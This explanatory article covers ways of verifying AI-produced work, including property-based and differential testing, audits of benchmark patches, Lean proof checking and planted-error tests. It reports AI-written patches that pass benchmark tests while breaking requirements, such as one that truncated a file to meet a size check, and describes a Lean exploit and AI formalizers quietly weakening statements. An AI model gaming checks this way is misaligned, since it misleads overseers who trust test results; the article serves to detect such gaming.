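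### Testing code with rules

Program code can be tested more directly, because a computer can run it on thousands of inputs in seconds, but it is hard to know the right output for each one. In *property-based testing*, the tester instead states a rule that every correct output must obey, and a program generates random inputs and looks for one whose output breaks it.

The table compares the faulty median function from earlier, which handles only one even length correctly, with a function that mistakenly returns the mean.

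| Rule | Faulty median function | Function that returns the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list does not change the result | Passes | Passes |
| Adding 10 to every number adds 10 to the result | Passes | Passes |
| Reversing every sign reverses the sign of the result | Fails on [1, 2, 3, 4] | Passes |
| At most half the numbers are above the result, and at most half are below | Passes | Fails on [1, 2, 9] |

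For [1, 2, 3, 4], the faulty function returns 3. Reversing every sign in the input should change the result to −3, but the function returns −2. A random search would therefore expose the bug quickly, even if no one had worked out that the median is 2.5. But each of these rules misses at least one of the two wrong functions, and testing a weak rule on a million random inputs would not make it stronger. The rules also have to come from the task's requirements, because a model that writes both the code and the rules can build the same mistake into both.

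### Comparing two programs

*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. It needs a trustworthy reference program instead of rules. Even then, a difference is not always an error, as with some SWE-bench patches.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to separate errors from harmless differences. An AI agent turns the task's instructions into a checklist, looks for requirements that a patch may violate, and writes tests for them. A test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. Another agent then compares the test with the instructions and rejects it if it checks for behaviour that nobody requested.

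The researchers applied this to 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. The patches came from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1,545 of them (34.4%) contained violations. In one task, the benchmark checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. One patch ensured this by cutting off the end of the first file, which corrupted it.

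The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose developers wrote its tests to avoid such gaps. DeepSWE accounted for 80% of violations, and without it the overall rate would be 18.6%.

A second audit of DeepSWE got a very different result. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared 1,344 passing patches with the reference solutions and found that 542 (40%) behaved differently on a stated requirement. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. A stricter AI review of those 47 confirmed 12 (0.9% of the passing patches), judged 20 harmless and could not decide about the other 15.

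The two audits covered different patches and models, but the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% is large enough to need explaining. Running the code can show that two programs differ, but deciding whether the difference violates the instructions takes judgement, and AI models made that judgement in both audits. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, while the 43.5% could be too high if the reviewing agent inferred requirements that vague instructions didn't state.

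The full TestJack audit is also expensive. It cost about $9 per patch on three of the benchmarks, judging by the savings Yao and colleagues report for a cheaper version. The cheaper version audits a few patches for each task and reuses their tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the violations for 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit agreed with only about half of its rejections. The researchers mainly blame vague instructions. For example, one task didn't make clear whether a file name could contain a colon. A test that assumes one reading can wrongly reject every patch based on the other.

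### Testing the tests

Tests written by AI can also be wrong. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to write tests that would reject known wrong patches, then ran each test on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Six faulty tests from a similar run were examined more closely, and each had a definite bug, such as importing code from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of the documented behaviour.

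An AI judge was not a good substitute for running the tests. Over four runs, it approved 92 tests as able to reject a wrong patch. Execution could settle 61 of these cases:

| Result on the correct patch | Result on the wrong patch | Value of the test | Approved tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Catches the error | 31 |
| Fail | Not relevant | Rejects correct code | 14 |
| Pass | Pass | Catches nothing | 16 |

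The judge was right about half the time. In one run, it rated the gaps as fixed by new tests in 7 of 8 benchmark tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one. The experiment was small, and newer models may write better tests. In later work on a set of training data, Rajan obtained tests that passed on the correct code and failed on the wrong patch in 290 of 324 cases.

Running a test on both versions takes little effort, but the setup can fail without warning. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, so it tested a patch that nobody had written. Rajan changed the procedure to stop with an error if any part of a patch does not apply.

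### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody has tested. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and results already proved, so readers don't have to follow the argument themselves.

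Formal verification makes it possible to trust proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks that they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

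People still have to check the statement and its definitions. The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of one half. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal version of this statement written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathematicians could therefore examine it long before there was a proof, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit one.

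Some problems do not yet have such a statement. In November 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous problem, could not yet be stated in Mathlib, because the library lacked definitions of both quantities that the conjecture equates.

The guarantee also applies only to what the kernel has checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. The security company had found that two parts of Lean gave different results when a program extracts a piece of text at an impossibly distant position. Lean's logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

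The kernel was sound. The false proof used a command that makes Lean accept the result of compiled code as correct, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone can find it with a single command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. Most ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

An earlier bug let Lean report success for proofs that the kernel had never properly checked. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced at least three of the proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. They recommend using up-to-date versions of Lean, checking the axioms, and running a separate program called comparator that allows only a conservative set of axioms.

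### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A correct proof can establish something other than what people wanted to know. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five collections of formal problems, including their many variants, for errors in the statements. Their software raised 4,833 warnings and in 398 cases mechanically confirmed an error, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem was false. The variants repeat many of the same problems, so these counts are not error rates.

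Some errors make a theorem trivial. One problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so its formal version ruled out every smaller number as a period, including zero. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption, and any conclusion followed from it. Other errors come from Lean's conventions, under which 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 minus 3 is also 0 for non-negative whole numbers.

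A statement can also contain a mistake copied from its source. One problem gave the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct left-hand side is u + x√3. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1, so the correct formula holds with n = 0. The left-hand side of the printed formula is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3.

Finding such errors requires mathematical knowledge, and the audit itself contains a mistake. It criticises a formal statement about linear maps for not requiring a vector space to be finite-dimensional, a condition it calls essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the formal version is correct and more general than the textbook's.

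In a case from November 2025, the formal statement matched a published problem, but not the one that mathematicians considered hard. Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, solved problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, with a proof in Lean. In the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Nguyễn, Buzzard, Xue and others examined what it had proved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, confirmed that the proof was correct but explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from the original paper, remained open.

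Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key assumption when restating the problem. Without that assumption, the result followed from a known theorem. Lean could not have detected the omission, because the proof was valid for the statement it received.

Authors can help by comparing what they proved with related statements. One package on Reservoir, a public index of Lean projects, disproves an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Its description lists the axioms used and includes a note that the result is weaker than another formal version of the problem.

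A simple way to catch some bad statements is to try to prove their negations. If a translation error has made a statement false, an easy disproof may reveal the error. Epoch AI builds this test into a benchmark of open problems by accepting a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. The test does not catch statements that are true but too weak.

AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean may be able to finish a proof by quietly making the statement easier. To prevent this, *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs the model to leave a hard proof unfinished, marked with Lean's placeholder "sorry", because "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem".

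### Planting errors in images

Many outputs have no formal statement or reference solution. For these, researchers can test the reviewer by planting errors and counting how many it catches. Because they planted the errors themselves, they don't need to find them first.

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, modified a diffusion model to create false details in chosen places in brain scans. They did this because labelling natural errors had proved unreliable. Two experts who marked false details in 50 images barely agreed (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). At each step, the researchers pushed small patches away from the true image and let the model keep the rest close to it. They weakened this push near the end so that the false details would blend in.

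Researchers planted two kinds of error in each of 1,450 images, some that contradicted the measurements and some that fitted them. The errors that fitted left an average measurement error of 0.003, lower than the 0.006 of the ordinary reconstructions, so a residual check would have passed them. When two experts tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions, they were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

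Kim and colleagues then trained a detector on these images. The table shows how often the detector would rank an image with an error above one without, where 50% is chance.

| Images | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Planted errors that contradict the measurements | 91% |
| Planted errors that fit the measurements | 77% |
| Natural errors from three restoration programs | 73% |

Some of what the detector learns carries over to natural errors, but judging it by the first row would overestimate how well it detects them. People labelled the natural errors by hand, so some of the detector's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. The method cannot plant convincing errors everywhere, because the diffusion model tends to remove them in smooth areas.

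### Planting errors in code and data

OpenAI has used planted errors to train AI critics for code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how people inserted bugs into programs written by a language model and explained each one as a reviewer would. The trained critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported some that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

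The same idea works for automatic graders. Rajan took correct answers to 40 scientific tasks and spoiled them in known ways, such as scaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong version. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to an answer in which every location was "not a number". AI agents that tried to trick these five graders had not found the weaknesses. Making the 780 spoiled answers required no language model, so the check takes little computation for anyone who already has a correct answer.

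### What 60 caught errors can show

Suppose a reviewer catches all of 60 planted errors. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is

(1 − m)⁶⁰

At a miss rate of 4.9%, this is 5%. Any higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

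| Planted errors caught | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 of 60 | 7.7% |
| 60 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 of 299 | 1.0% |

The miss rate is the same as the false-acceptance rate. A reviewer who rejects everything would also catch all 60 planted errors, so the test must include correct outputs to give an approval ratio. The reviewer must not know which cases are planted, and the errors must be separate trials, because sixty copies of one bug would mostly show whether the reviewer can catch that bug.

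The hardest condition to meet is that planted errors must be as difficult to catch as natural ones. Suppose 80% of natural errors resemble the planted ones, and the reviewer always misses the other 20%. The true miss rate is then at least 20%, even though the reviewer caught all 60 planted errors. Planting 10,000 more of the same kind would not reveal the missed errors. Regularity priors make this condition especially hard to meet because the errors they cause tend to occur in unusual cases that the tester may not think of.

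Testers can check the condition by collecting natural errors that were found independently, such as by a later standard scan or a user's bug report, and measuring how many the reviewer misses. Even this sample may be too easy, since it leaves out errors that nobody has found. A limit of 5% is therefore best read as applying to the kinds of error in the test.

### Choosing tests for three cases

Suppose an accelerated brain scan shows a small bright spot that could be a lesion. The radiologist should first check the same place in the other sequences from that examination, which are already available. If those are inconclusive, someone with the raw data can edit the image to replace the spot with normal tissue, then undo any part of the edit that the scanner would have recorded, so that the image still fits the data. If the result looks like a normal brain, the fast scan doesn't establish that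 the spot is there, and the patient needs a standard scan of the area. If a trace of the spot remains, the scanner recorded something there, although it could have been caused by the patient moving. Generating more reconstructions with the same network would add little.

For the faulty median patch, the developer should first run the new test on the old code to confirm that it fails there. The patch passes the new test, so the developer should next compare it on random lists with an independent program, such as Python's `statistics.median`. A list such as [1, 2, 3, 4] exposes the error. Without an independent program, the rule about reversed signs would find the same bug. A formal proof would be excessive here, and it would still require the developer to define the median correctly.

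Suppose an AI-written article claims that Walters and Wilder found 18% of GPT-4's references to be fabricated. A search for the title shows whether the paper exists, but someone must open it to check whether it gives that figure for GPT-4. If an AI checker does the reading, an editor can test it with a copy of the passage in which the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are swapped. If the checker still approves the claim, it is not using the passage properly, and its approval of the original is weak evidence. For a batch of thousands of citations, the editor can mix in 60 with known errors, including real papers that do not support the claim, to measure how many the checker catches, and some correct ones to measure false alarms.
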